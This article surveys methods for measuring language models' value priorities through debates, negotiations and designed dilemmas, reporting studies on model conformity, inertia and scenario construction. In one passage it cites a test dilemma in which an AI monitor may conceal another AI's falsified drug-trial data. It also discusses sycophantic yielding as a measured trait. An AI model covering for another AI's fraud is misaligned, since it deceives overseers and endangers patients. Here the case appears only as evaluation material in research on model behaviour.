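# Using debate and negotiation between language models to measure their value priorities

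## What value exchanges between models are meant to measure

Language models often receive requests in which two values conflict. Since about 2025, researchers have tried to find out which values a model puts first by having models argue or bargain with one another over such cases. They infer the model's priorities from the verdicts, arguments and concessions in the transcripts. This information is useful to people who let a model give advice, settle disputes or act for them, because nobody can write an instruction for every conflict in advance.

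An employee might ask a colleague whether job cuts are coming, when the colleague knows that they are but learned it in confidence. Honesty and promise-keeping are both values, meaning general considerations that count for or against many different actions. They conflict in this case because fully serving one means giving up some of the other. The colleague could partly serve both by replying "I can't talk about that", which tells no lie and keeps the letter of the promise but probably gives the secret away.

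A value priority is a tendency to favour one value over another when they conflict. One answer does not establish a tendency, because models generate text with some randomness. A model asked the job-cuts question ten times may answer "tell" seven times and "stay silent" three. A model's baseline position is the answer it gives most often when it has no role, opponent or audience.

In an exchange, a model also has a stance, which is the side it defends. The experimenter can assign the stance, either outright ("argue that the colleague should tell") or through a role ("you are the manager who asked for secrecy"). The model can also choose its own stance, which need not match its baseline position. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) first measured what four models already believed across 300 scenarios. It then asked each model to choose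 a side to defend before a judge whose persona was written to clash with those beliefs, and repeated the question with no persona. A model that changes sides to suit the judge has chosen its stance, but the choice reflects the audience as well as the question.

### Three forms of exchange

In an open debate, each model gives its own verdict instead of arguing an assigned side, and may revise it. *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (Sachdeva and van Nuenen, 2025) reports such debates between GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash on 1,000 quarrels from a Reddit community where people describe what they did and ask who was at fault. Each model picked one of five verdicts and explained it, read the others' answers, and answered again, until they agreed or four rounds had passed. The models were instructed to change a verdict where necessary, but not solely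 to reach consensus. In the job-cuts case, a researcher would record each model's verdict on what the colleague should do, the values it cites, and whether it changes its verdict.

A debate with assigned sides looks similar but supports much weaker conclusions. In *Value-Rich, Differently Organized*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) took 60 topics from a collection of Chinese competitive debates, generated matching debates with five AI systems, and used a language model to label the values behind each argument. The AI debates appealed to at least as many values as the human ones, but combined a wider mix in each turn. Li and colleagues present these results as facts about the text and explicitly decline to infer a model's beliefs or moral commitments from them. I think they are right, because a model told to defend silence will praise promise-keeping regardless of what it would have said unprompted.

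In a negotiation, the parties must agree on one joint plan and can trade concessions. *Learning to Negotiate* (2026) uses 25 pairs of opposed personas, with instructions such as putting personal gain above everything or revealing information only to those who need it. A separate model checks whether both agents have explicitly consented to the same actionable plan. The paper uses this setup for training, but it can also be used for measurement. For example, agents speaking for the employee and the manager might agree that the colleague says nothing today and the manager announces the cuts by Friday. Neither value wins outright in this plan, so the evidence is what each side conceded to reach it.

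### Why a conflict and not a questionnaire

A model can give both honesty and promise-keeping the top mark on a questionnaire, which doesn't show which it would choose when the two conflict. *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) argues that a priority is a relative ordering, visible only when competing values force a trade-off. The study gave ten models a 40-item questionnaire written for humans and a large set of conflict scenarios, then compared each value's relative standing in the two. In the scenarios, benevolence and tradition rose in all ten models, while power and conformity fell in nine. The scenarios were also far more concrete than the questionnaire items, so the forced choice may not account for the whole shift. A model's verdict on a scenario may also differ from what it does when it acts.

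A conflict yields a result for one pair of values. A ranking needs more. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), most formal work assumes that preferences are complete, so that for any A and B either A is at least as good as B or the reverse, and many theorists add transitivity:

$$A \succcurlyeq B \ \text{ and } \ B \succcurlyeq C \ \Rightarrow \ A \succcurlyeq C$$

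Ten values make 45 pairs, and a model's choices between them may not fit a single ranking. For example, it could favour honesty over promise-keeping, promise-keeping over kindness, and kindness over honesty. *Are Dilemmas and Conflicts in LLM Alignment Solvable?* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) allows for this by representing priorities as arrows between values. An arrow runs from A₁ to A₂ in a context C if the model's distribution over decisions, p(D | A₁, A₂, C), favours A₁. The arrows can form a loop, and a new context can reverse them, so a single ranking is a hypothesis that may be false.

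### What a choice leaves hidden

Economists have argued for most of a century about whether people's choices show how they rank their options. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed defining preference by choice, without any reference to mental states, an idea that became known as revealed preference. On this definition, if the colleague tells when they could have stayed silent, they prefer telling, and the preference consists of nothing beyond that choice. The proposal was influential, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, economists have largely not gone as far as Samuelson.

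The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen (1977), in *Rational Fools*, objected that a choice may be a compromise among many considerations, so the choice alone does not show the motive behind it. In his best-known example, retold in Osmani's *Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen*, a guest leaves the last apple on the table but happily takes one when there are several. Judged by the choices alone, the guest prefers no apple to an apple and also an apple to no apple. This violates the weak axiom of revealed preference, which forbids choosing y over x after having chosen x over y. The choices make sense once we know that the guest likes apples and does not want to look greedy. Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, concluded more generally that nobody can call a set of choices consistent or inconsistent without referring to something outside them, such as objectives,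 values or norms.

Nearly the same objection applies to models. Suppose a model recommends telling the employee, but recommends silence once the prompt mentions that the manager will read the reply. The model may have no settled priority, or it may consistently avoid exposing people to reprisals, a third value that the experimenter did not list. Even a consistent preference for silence could come from a high regard for promises, caution about legal trouble, or a trained habit of avoiding confidential information.

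Suzumura (2008) offered a partial solution: revealed-preference methods still work if the analyst treats the norm in force as part of the situation. Taking the last apple is then a different choice from taking one of several. Experimenters who work with models are unusually well placed to do this because they write the whole prompt and can run the job-cuts case hundreds of times, with and without the manager, on a model that remembers none of the earlier runs. However, they cannot list every norm the model learned in training.

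### Schwartz's ten values

Ranking values requires a list of them. Li and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues both take theirs from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. His *Understanding values* (2022) arranges ten broad values in a circle, with compatible values side by side and conflicting ones opposite.

| Value | Concern | Group |
|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | Thinking and acting for oneself | Openness to change |
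| Stimulation | Novelty, excitement, challenge | Openness to change |
| Hedonism | One's own pleasure | Between openness to change and self-enhancement |
| Achievement | Success by society's standards | Self-enhancement |
| Power | Status, control of people and resources | Self-enhancement |
| Universalism | The welfare of everyone, and of nature | Self-transcendence |
| Benevolence | The welfare of people close to one | Self-transcendence |
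| Security | Safety and stability, personal and social | Conservation |
| Conformity | Not upsetting others or breaking norms | Conservation |
| Tradition | Respect for inherited customs and religion | Conservation |

Openness to change lies opposite conservation, and self-enhancement opposite self-transcendence. The circle therefore indicates which pairs should make real conflicts.

The list of ten values fits the job-cuts case badly because it includes neither honesty nor promise-keeping. Li and colleagues describe benevolence as care for close others, responsibility and loyalty, which covers keeping the promise and arguably also giving a worried workmate an honest answer. A coder could therefore label both sides "benevolence", and the data would not show the conflict. Sachdeva and van Nuenen avoided this problem by using 48 narrower values, including honest communication, but their list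 isn't based on a theory of which values oppose each other.

Schwartz also claims that human values transcend particular actions and situations, and that each person's values form an ordered system. The European Social Survey (2023), whose questionnaire includes his values, gives the example of honesty, which may matter at work or in school, in business and politics, with friends or strangers. We can't assume that a model's values work the same way. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Psycho-Lexical Approach for Constructing Value Systems in Large Language Models*, object that psychologists established and validated these values for humans, and derive five factors for models instead: social responsibility, risk-taking, rule-following, self-competence and rationality. They ran 33 models under 21 prompts each and treated the 693 combinations as separate subjects. A psychologist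 would not count one person in 21 moods as 21 people, but it is an open question whether doing the equivalent with models is a mistake.

### Where the method came from

The ten values came from psychology, and the debate format came from work on supervising AI. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a way for humans to oversee systems that know more than they do. Two agents answer a question and take turns making short statements, and a human decides which of them gave the most true, useful information. The proposal relies on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie in this game. In the paper's first experiment, two agents argued over images of handwritten digits by revealing six pixels to a weak classifier, whose accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9%. Unlike the digit task, the job-cuts case has no right answer that anyone can check, so a researcher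 who uses debate there learns about the debaters.

Most earlier studies measured models' values with single prompts. Tang and colleagues cite a case from DailyDilemmas in which an AI monitor finds that an AI scientist has falsified drug-trial data and must either report it or protect the sick children who depend on the drug. The model being tested picks an option, and there is no further exchange. *What's the most important value?* (Liu, Liu and Yu, 2025) added a conversation. Seven models chose between two decisions in 1,613 everyday scenarios, and four of them then faced GPT-4 defending the opposite decision for up to five rounds. On a measure of how far their priorities had changed by the end, ChatGPT scored 0.64 and GPT-4 scored 0.14. The conversation was still used to test an answer the model had already given. Later that year, Sachdeva and van Nuenen used debates to study the exchange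 itself.

### Three readings of one transcript

Suppose a model in such an exchange concludes that the colleague should keep the secret and press the manager to announce the cuts soon. On the stable-ordering reading, the model ranks promise-keeping above honesty and would do so elsewhere. On the context-dependent reading, the model favours promise-keeping in this workplace with this opponent, but its ranking would change systematically with the setting. Zhang and colleagues defend a version of this reading in which a model holds many potential orderings and the context determines which one appears. Liu and colleagues report a possible example, in which GPT-4 ranked hedonism above achievement and conformity in scenarios about marriage, but below both in scenarios about physical well-being. On the role-performance reading, the model gave the answer its role called for, which may differ from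 what it would favour unprompted.

The transcript fits all three. They separate only when the experimenter changes one feature of the exchange and holds the rest fixed.

| What changes | Stable ordering | Context-dependent priorities | Role performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opponent | The same value comes out ahead | The ranking shifts, and shifts the same way whenever that kind of opponent returns | The side holds for as long as the role does |
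| Role | Arguments follow the role, but the disfavoured value gets a weaker defence or earlier concessions | The ranking moves with the role, even on matters the role description leaves out | The side flips with the role, and both sides get an equally strong defence |
| Audience | Tone changes, the verdict does not | The verdict shifts predictably from one audience to another | The verdict shifts only if the part includes winning that audience over |
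| Wording, with the facts the same | No change | No change, unless the new words suggest a different setting | No change, unless the new words suggest a different part |

A model with a perfectly stable ordering of values may still give different verdicts in different cases. If the employee is about to sign a mortgage, more depends on honesty, and a model that usually favours keeping promises may reasonably choose "tell". A fair test therefore changes the setting but keeps the stakes the same. If rewording the case without changing its meaning flips the verdict at random, the model has no priority to measure and none of the readings holds.

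Role performance is also hard to isolate, because a model may still be playing a role after its assigned one is removed. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) summarises a view that a model computes many characters, including the helpful assistant. On this view, the baseline position would belong to the assistant character. It would still be worth measuring, because the assistant is the character most users meet.

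The same interpretation may not fit a model in every setting. In *Advising or Convincing?* (2026), researchers first made six models pick a side on each of 220 contested questions. When told to argue a given side, all six did so at close to full strength, with almost no trace of their own pick, much as the role-performance interpretation predicts. When asked for advice on the same questions, all six leaned towards the side they had picked.

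## Writing conflicts that force a choice between values

A test can rank only the values that its scenarios set against each other. Researchers therefore have to choose which values to include and which pairs to test before they write the scenarios.

### Choosing the values and the pairs

Schwartz's ten values are too broad for the job-cuts case, because both sides count as benevolence. *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?* (Chiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses 16 values taken from Claude's Constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec, which set out how the two developers want their models to behave. These include truthfulness and privacy, which nearly match the values in conflict in the job-cuts case, although a promise involves more than privacy.

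Lists of values can also come from what models say in use. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) started from 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations. These values form about 5.5 million possible pairs, of which the study sampled 150,000 at random. Sampling this widely is a good way to find where models differ, but it provides very little information about any single pair.

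*A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations* (Schwartz, 2023) places only ten of the 45 pairs of values from the shorter list in direct opposition. Power and achievement oppose universalism and benevolence (four pairs), and self-direction and stimulation oppose security, conformity and tradition (six pairs). A researcher with 900 scenarios to write could allot 90 to each of these ten pairs or 20 to each of the 45. Scenarios for the opposed pairs are also easier to write. An act that serves power often harms someone's welfare, but it often serves achievement too, so power and achievement are harder to put in conflict.

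However, the ten pairs can't produce a single ranking. They might show that a model puts benevolence above power and security above stimulation, but no chain of comparisons connects benevolence to security. Hedonism, which straddles two groups, is left out. The design also can't reveal some inconsistencies. Tang and colleagues allow for loops in a model's priorities, but the smallest loop needs three values that all conflict with one another, and the ten pairs contain no such set. The pairs also omit some ordinary conflicts. For example, a manager who must choose between hiring a friend and hiring a stronger candidate is weighing benevolence against universalism, which are neighbours on Schwartz's circle.

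Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026) took a middle course in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*. They used a refined version of Schwartz's list with 19 values and paired only values from different groups, which left 132 of the 171 possible pairs. Applying the same rule to the original ten values, with hedonism assigned to one of its two groups, gives 37 pairs. These connect all ten values and omit only eight pairs of closely related ones, so this set is probably the best default for anyone who wants a ranking.

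Schwartz's theory describes people, and the evidence that its oppositions hold for models is mixed. *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (2025) looked for directions in models' internal activity that correspond to the ten values, both when a model expresses them unprompted and when it is instructed to. The parts shared by the two kinds of expression formed clusters much like Schwartz's groups, but the parts that differed did not form his circle. In *Beyond Value Benchmarks*, Zheng, Ren and colleagues (2026) had 35 people and 12 models rank the same 140 moral statements. Some model families matched the human structure much better than others, and even a model with a good overall match could have distortions in particular regions. Two values that conflict in one model may therefore be compatible in another, which is a reason to keep some pairs that the theory does not oppose.

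### What a usable conflict needs

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas*, a person in a genuine dilemma is required to do each of two acts and can do either but not both, and neither requirement overrides the other. Philosophers disagree about whether genuine dilemmas exist. A value test needs only the weaker condition that neither side is plainly right, so that reasonable people would disagree about the case. It also needs neutral wording, because otherwise a model may be responding to a sympathetic description of one side.

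In Plato's example, a man borrows a weapon from a friend, who then goes out of his mind and asks for it back. This would make a poor test item because nearly everyone agrees that the man should not return it yet, and because he can return it once the friend recovers, serving both values in the end. Schwartz (2022) notes that people commonly pursue competing values through different acts at different times. A scenario should therefore center on a single act with a deadline. In the job-cuts case, the employee might have to accept or decline another job tonight, days before the manager announces the cuts.

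Poole and Jahanbakhsh had three language models check whether the two sides of each scenario really conflicted, whether both were comparably defensible and whether the rhetoric was balanced. The models also named one main value for each side, and these had to match the pair the scenario was written for. This method takes little effort, but it risks being circular. If the checkers put honesty far above promise-keeping, they may reject good conflicts between the two as lopsided, and the test would lose cases in which similar models have a strong priority.

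Data on human disagreement are a safer guide where they exist. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) scored each of 1,618 disputes by how far human commenters agreed on the verdict, from 0.5 for an even split to 1.0 for unanimity. A score near 0.5 is direct evidence that neither side is plainly right, at least to that community.

### The solver test

De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, check by machine whether a scenario leaves room for a compromise. A language model reads passages from four novels, picks out dilemmas, and translates each into logic: a premise *P* that describes the situation and two duties, *D*₁ and *D*₂. A solver, which is a program that determines whether a set of logical statements can all be true together, then tests three conditions:

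$$P \wedge D_1 \ \text{is possible}, \qquad P \wedge D_2 \ \text{is possible}, \qquad P \wedge D_1 \wedge D_2 \ \text{is impossible}$$

Of 185 candidates from the novels, 156 passed. In a separate batch of 130 dilemmas that a model invented, 101 passed. The most common fault, found in 20 of the failures, was allowing a compromise that met both duties.

To apply the test to the job-cuts case, suppose the premise allows the colleague three replies. Honesty requires saying nothing false. The promise can be read narrowly, as a duty not to say that cuts are coming, or broadly, as a duty not to let the employee find out.

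| Reply | Honesty | Narrow promise | Broad promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes, cuts are coming" | Kept | Broken | Broken |
| "No, there are no cuts" | Broken | Kept | Kept |
| "I can't discuss that" | Kept | Kept | Broken if the refusal gives the secret away |

The reply "I can't discuss that" satisfies both duties on the narrow reading, so the case fails the test. The writer can fix this by adopting the broad reading and adding to the premise that the employee will take a refusal as a yes. No reply then satisfies both duties, and the case passes.

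This repair changes what the case measures, because the colleague can now keep the promise only by lying. A model that chooses to tell may be unwilling to lie, even if it takes promises very seriously. The alternative is to leave the third reply open and record it as a separate outcome, which also shows how often a model tries to avoid the choice. Poole and Jahanbakhsh instead told the model to take a clear side even when the trade-offs are close. This produces a verdict every time, but hides whether the model would have compromised without that instruction. Running the case both ways takes little extra work and avoids the problem. Negotiation scenarios should leave room for partial compromises, because the concessions a model makes are the evidence.

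As De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues acknowledge, the solver checks the translation into logic, not the story. Their instructions encourage the translating model to write the duties as direct opposites, "X" and "not X", when the values conflict. Duties written that way can never both be met, even if the story allows a compromise, so the pass rate is weak evidence about the novels themselves. The worked example in the same instructions, in which a man steals bread for a starving child, would fail the test. A premise should describe the situation before the choice, but this one already states that he has stolen the bread, which makes the duty not to steal impossible to meet from the start.

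The solver also can't determine whether one duty outweighs the other. Plato's example of the weapon would pass if the friend's demand had to be met or refused today, although hardly anyone would hand over the weapon.

### Where the scenarios come from

Real disputes have details that nobody would think to invent, and they often come with human verdicts. They are hard to find in chat logs, though. Among 10,000 opening requests to a chatbot, Poole and Jahanbakhsh found 92 that asked for personal advice, and only 23 of those contained a value conflict. Online forums, including the Reddit community that Sachdeva and van Nuenen used, have far more, but models have probably been trained on them. A model trained on a dispute and its comments may repeat the commenters' verdict, a problem called training-data contamination.

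Russo and colleagues dealt with this by taking posts from the second half of 2024, having GPT-4o-mini retell them in neutral language, and asking it three times whether each retelling came from the forum. They kept the 7.2% that it never flagged. However, a model can memorise a story without being able to identify its source, and developers may have trained newer models on the original posts. The 7.2% they kept may also be unusual disputes.

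Fiction supplies high-stakes conflicts with well-drawn people on both sides, but contamination is worse because models have been trained on both the famous novels and much commentary on them. Moving a plot to a new setting with new characters should help, though a model may still recognise the story. The mix of values also depends on the books. In the solver study, *Les Misérables* provided 88 of the 185 candidates, and compassion was the most frequent value in the whole pool.

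Templates give the most control. Chiu and colleagues asked two models questions such as "Which is more important to uphold". They used every pair of their 16 values, in both orders and five phrasings, for a total of 1,200 questions. The resulting rankings had little in common with those inferred from the same models' choices in detailed scenarios. Both models ranked privacy 14th when asked directly but first in the scenarios. Bare templates are therefore a poor substitute for scenarios, but a full story with a few replaceable details keeps much of a template's control.

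Language models now write most large collections of value conflicts. *DailyDilemmas* (2024) contains 1,360 everyday conflicts, each with two possible actions and the values behind them. Chiu and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet expand 1,040 yes-or-no questions about AI behaviour into more than 10,000 dilemmas, called AIRiskDilemmas, which researchers were still using in 2026. Models can write equal numbers of conflicts for every pair of values on a list, whereas conflicts taken from forums or novels cover the pairs unevenly. But each model has its own style and writes about some topics more often than others, so Zhang, Sleight and colleagues split the writing among three models.

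Model-written actions also tend to involve several values at once, as *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) notes about AIRiskDilemmas. In the falsified drug trial, reporting the fraud serves truthfulness, while concealing it serves both protection and collaboration with the other AI. If a model conceals the fraud, the choice counts toward both values and doesn't show which one mattered. Poole and Jahanbakhsh reduce this problem by assigning one main value to each side, although their scenarios may still involve secondary values.

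### Easy cases and how to filter them

A conflict with an obvious answer doesn't show how models differ. If a colleague's secret were that the building is on fire, for example, every model would reveal it. Such easy cases are common. Russo and colleagues found that models matched human verdicts well where nearly everyone agreed, and much less well where people were split.

To remove easy cases, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues ran 12 models on every scenario. They scored each response on both values in the pair, from 0 (strongly opposes the value) to 6 (strongly favours it). They measured disagreement as the larger of the two values' standard deviations across models, and counted a scenario as divisive if this was 1.5 or above. Over 70,000 of roughly 300,000 scenarios showed substantial disagreement across most of the models.

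Keeping only the scenarios on which models disagree suits a study of how models differ, but it distorts a study of what any one model prioritises. Chiu and colleagues found that every flagship model they tested ranked privacy first or second. A filter for disagreement would discard many of the scenarios that reveal this shared priority, making the models look more different than they are. It may also favour badly written scenarios that models interpret differently. Filtering on human disagreement instead avoids the first problem, as does keeping a random sample of unfiltered scenarios for comparison.

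### Matched versions of one conflict

Researchers can't tell from one scenario, even a good one, whether a verdict came from the values in conflict or from how the question was framed. They can test this by writing several versions that each differ in one respect.

| Version | Change to the job-cuts case | What a different verdict suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Sides swapped | "Deny it" comes before "tell her" in the list of options | The model favours a position in the list |
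| Wording reversed | "Should the colleague keep the secret?" replaces "Should the colleague tell?" | The model leans towards yes or no |
| Slanted | The colleague adds "I gave my word", or "she deserves to know" | The model follows the user's slant |
| Stakes changed | The employee signs a mortgage tonight, or a leak would end talks that could save half the jobs | The priority depends on what is at risk |
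| New story | A nurse has learned in confidence that a ward will close | The priority depends on the setting |

Suppose a model chooses "tell" in eight of ten runs when that option comes first and in four of ten when it comes second. The 60% average is a better estimate of its leaning towards honesty than the result from either order alone, and the gap of 40 percentage points measures the effect of position.

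Slanted versions of a scenario need a neutral one for comparison. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues wrote two slanted versions of each neutral scenario, one favouring each value, because models often did not take a firm position on neutral questions.

Changes in stakes are different, because a sensible model should respond to them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses Sartre's student, who must choose between joining the fight against the Germans and staying with his mother. On one view, he should go if he could make a real difference to the war and stay if he could not. For the same reason, the point at which a model's verdict on the job-cuts case changes is more informative than a single verdict. A researcher can raise the employee's possible loss in steps, from a cancelled holiday to a mortgage she can't pay, and record where the model switches from keeping quiet to telling her.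 The smaller the loss at which it switches, the more weight it gives honesty relative to the promise.

Each change can introduce something unintended. The mortgage adds security to a case about honesty and promises, so the writer should label the values again and repeat the solver test. Chiu and colleagues found that, averaged over ten models, justice ranked 6.9 places higher and truthfulness 3.8 places lower when they concerned humans than when they concerned other AI systems. Replacing the employee with an AI agent could therefore change how models rank the values in the case.

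Two orders, two wordings, three slants and three levels of stakes make 36 versions of each story. With 12 stories per pair of values and ten runs of each version, ten pairs need 43,200 runs and 45 pairs need 194,400, not counting any debates or negotiations between models. A smaller design uses both orders throughout but varies the wording, slant and stakes one at a time from the neutral version. This cuts the 36 versions to 12, but it can't show whether, for example, a slanted question has more effect when the stakes are low.

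## Running open debates and measuring who yields to whom

Once researchers have a set of conflicts, they can let models discuss them and record which models change sides. The results depend heavily on the protocol, the rules for who speaks when, who sees what, and when the exchange ends. Sachdeva and van Nuenen ran the same 1,000 Reddit disputes under two protocols. GPT-4.1 almost never changed its verdict under the first, but under the second it was the model most influenced by verdicts it had just read.

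To make the disputes hard, the study used the 1,000 posts on which human commenters disagreed most, out of 3,272 from the first three months of 2025. A model could blame the poster, the other party, both or neither, or ask for more information.

### Answering at the same time or in turn

In a simultaneous debate, every model gives its first verdict without seeing the others' verdicts. Suppose two models discuss the job-cuts case. If both write "tell", the debate ends. If one writes "tell" and the other "stay silent", each reads the other's text, and both answer again at the same time, for up to four rounds. Because they answer at the same time, both models can switch sides in the same round and still disagree.

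In a sequential debate, the first model gives a verdict and an explanation, and the second reads both before giving its own. If there is a third model, it reads the first two verdicts before answering. Only the first model's opening verdict is therefore independent of the others. If the models disagree, they debate for another round in the same order.

One of the published sequential debates concerns a man who won't spend his savings on a Disneyland trip that his girlfriend calls a dealbreaker. Gemini 2.0 Flash spoke first and blamed the girlfriend. Claude 3.7 Sonnet blamed nobody. GPT-4.1 began its first message by agreeing with Claude, so the debate does not show what GPT-4.1 would have answered alone. Gemini kept its verdict in the second round, blamed both partners in the third, and blamed nobody in the fourth, so the debate counts as a consensus that nobody was at fault.

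### Who changed sides

In the simultaneous debates, the models agreed in the first round on between half and two thirds of the disputes. The percentages below are shares of all 1,000 disputes, including those where first-round agreement left nothing to revise.

| Pair | Changed its first verdict | Still disagreed after four rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Claude and GPT-4.1 | Claude 28.2%, GPT-4.1 3.1% | 9.4% |
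| Claude and Gemini | Claude 34.1%, Gemini 33.3% | 11.5% |
| GPT-4.1 and Gemini | GPT-4.1 0.6%, Gemini 41.2% | 17.4% |

GPT-4.1 and Gemini began with different verdicts on 464 disputes and agreed on 290 after debating. GPT-4.1 changed its verdict in only six debates, so in at least 284 of those agreements Gemini adopted GPT-4.1's verdict. GPT-4.1 had blamed the other party in 85% of its first verdicts, and Gemini in 51%. Someone who saw only the agreed verdicts would think both models were as lenient towards the poster as GPT-4.1.

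The pattern reversed when the models took turns. When Claude spoke before GPT-4.1, nearly 90% of debates ended in the first round, compared with 66% when neither saw the other's answer first. When GPT-4.1 spoke before Claude, only 40% did. Claude therefore agreed with GPT-4.1 less often after reading its verdict than without seeing it, which looks more like contrariness than independence. Gemini, when it spoke second, went along with either partner about 90% of the time.

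In three-way sequential debates, the models reached consensus on nearly every dispute, but the speaking order affected which verdict they agreed on. When GPT-4.1 spoke first and Claude last, the models ended up blaming the other party in over 70% of disputes. This effect disappeared when Claude spoke second.

### Separating inertia from conformity

Sachdeva and van Nuenen use two terms for these patterns. Inertia is a model's tendency to repeat its own earlier verdict, and conformity is its tendency to adopt verdicts that other participants have already given. To estimate both at once, they fitted a multinomial model, a statistical model that predicts which of several options someone will choose. It gives each possible verdict *v* a score:

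$$s(v) = \theta_{mv} + \phi_{dv} + \alpha_m \,[v = \text{own last verdict}] + \gamma^{\text{prev}}_m \, n^{\text{prev}}_v + \gamma^{\text{within}}_m \, n^{\text{within}}_v$$

The scores then become probabilities:

$$P(v) = \frac{e^{s(v)}}{\sum_{u} e^{s(u)}}$$

The terms have the following meanings:

- θ is model *m*'s general leaning towards a verdict across all disputes, such as GPT-4.1's leaning towards clearing the poster.
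- φ is the pull of dispute *d* itself towards a verdict, which is the same for every model.
- α is inertia. It raises the score of the verdict that the model gave in the previous round and adds nothing to the others.
- γ-prev is conformity to earlier rounds. It multiplies the number of times a verdict came up in those rounds.
- γ-within is conformity within the current round. It multiplies the number of models that have already given the verdict in this round, so it plays no part in simultaneous debates.

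Consider the job-cuts case with only two verdicts, "tell" and "stay silent", which are otherwise equally likely for the model, and set the counts from earlier rounds aside. GPT-4.1 said "tell" in the last round, and one other model has just said "stay silent" in this one. "Tell" scores 2.12 from inertia and "stay silent" scores 2.22 from conformity, so GPT-4.1 keeps its verdict with this probability:

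$$\frac{e^{2.12}}{e^{2.12}+e^{2.22}} \approx 0.48$$

For Claude the two scores are 1.48 and 0.03, which gives 0.81. The same arithmetic covers Gemini and other numbers of dissenters.

| Model | Inertia | Conformity, earlier rounds | Conformity, same round | Keeps verdict: no dissenter | One dissenter | Two dissenters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 2.12 | 0.26 | 2.22 | 89% | 48% | 9% |
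| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.48 | 0.39 | 0.03 | 81% | 81% | 81% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 1.02 | −0.01 | 1.65 | 73% | 35% | 9% |

GPT-4.1 thus has both the highest inertia and the highest same-round conformity of the three models. When one dissenter speaks just before it, its chance of keeping its verdict falls from 89% to 48%. This is the largest drop a single dissenter causes in any of the three, although Gemini, which has less inertia, ends up with an even lower chance. Claude hardly reacts to verdicts from the same round but gives the most weight to those from earlier rounds.

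These percentages are rough. Sachdeva and van Nuenen also tried a version in which inertia and conformity can reinforce each other. It fits the data better and lowers the figures for one dissenter to about 43% for GPT-4.1 and 74% for Claude, but the order of the models stays the same.

A high inertia score also doesn't necessarily mean that a model is stubborn. The equation has a term for each model's general leaning and a term for each dispute, but none for how a particular model judges a particular dispute. If GPT-4.1 repeats "tell" because it judges the case for telling to be strong, that repetition counts as inertia, even though it is evidence of the model's value priorities.

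### Why the first answer has to be on record

A model's final verdict depends on its inertia and conformity as well as its priority, so the verdict can suggest the wrong priority. Suppose a model leans towards "tell" by one point on the score scale and answers "tell" 73% of the time when it goes first. If it had GPT-4.1's conformity and went second, after a model that answered "stay silent", it would answer "tell" only 23% of the time. A researcher who took this verdict as the model's priority would wrongly conclude that it puts promises above honesty. With Claude's conformity, it would still answer "tell" 73% of the time.

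The remedy is to record each model's independent first-round answer, preferably several times. In a simultaneous debate every model gives one, but in a sequential debate only the first speaker does, so the others need a separate run. Even an independent first-round answer may differ from the one a model would give when judging alone. Gemini, for example, cleared the poster about twice as often when its instructions announced a debate as when it judged alone.

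Instructions also affect how much models yield. Sachdeva and van Nuenen's standard prompt put the correct verdict first and consensus second, and deleting this passage made no difference. When a new prompt made consensus and correctness equally important, all three models changed their verdicts more often. GPT-4.1 had the largest increase but remained the least flexible. Sachdeva and van Nuenen write that consensus did not rise, although in their own figures unresolved disputes fell from 17.4% to 7.3% for GPT-4.1 and Gemini and from 9.4% to 6.2% for Claude and GPT-4.1. A prompt that told the models to convince their opponent had the opposite effect, and unresolved disputes rose in every pair. The ranking of models by flexibility therefore seems more robust than any particular rate of verdict changes.

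Another 15,000 debates added open-weight models, bringing the total to over 30,000. DeepSeek-V3.2 had similar inertia (2.29) to GPT-4.1 but differed in conformity. Its same-round figure was −0.70, so hearing a verdict made it slightly less likely to give the same one. Llama 3.1 8B changed its verdict more often than any other model (45%) but still failed to reach agreement in 28–31% of disputes, about twice as often as the larger 70B version. Frequent changes of verdict can therefore be a sign of instability rather than of yielding to another model.

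Sachdeva and van Nuenen ran each experiment only once, so a given dispute might end differently on a second run, though averages over 1,000 disputes should be more stable. Their models, apart from DeepSeek, date from early 2025 or before, and none of them reasoned at length before answering.

Newer models may yield much less. Qian (2026), in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, had GPT-5.6 models, Qwen3.8-27B and Inkling discuss 50 survey questions on political and social issues. The models switched answers in only 4–5% of turns and still held their original answer at the end of a debate in 92–97% of comparisons, partly because they often agreed from the start. How much agreement they expressed depended heavily on their instructions. They strongly agreed with 71–96% of the messages they answered when told to seek common ground, but with only 10–19% when told to stress-test every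 position. The number of concessions or objections in a transcript is therefore poor evidence of what a model's verdict will be.

### Whether yielding shows openness to reasons

A defender of these models could object that "conformity" is an unfair name for changing an answer in response to an argument. If GPT-4.1 drops "tell" after Claude points out that the colleague gave her word, GPT-4.1 may be responding to a consideration it had missed. The instructions invited such changes.

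*Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) provides some evidence for this reply. It had models of different strengths argue with an assistant. When the assistant already held an opinion, stronger models were better at changing that opinion, as one would expect if the quality of the arguments mattered. When it held none, the strongest persuader did only 6.3 percentage points better than the weakest.

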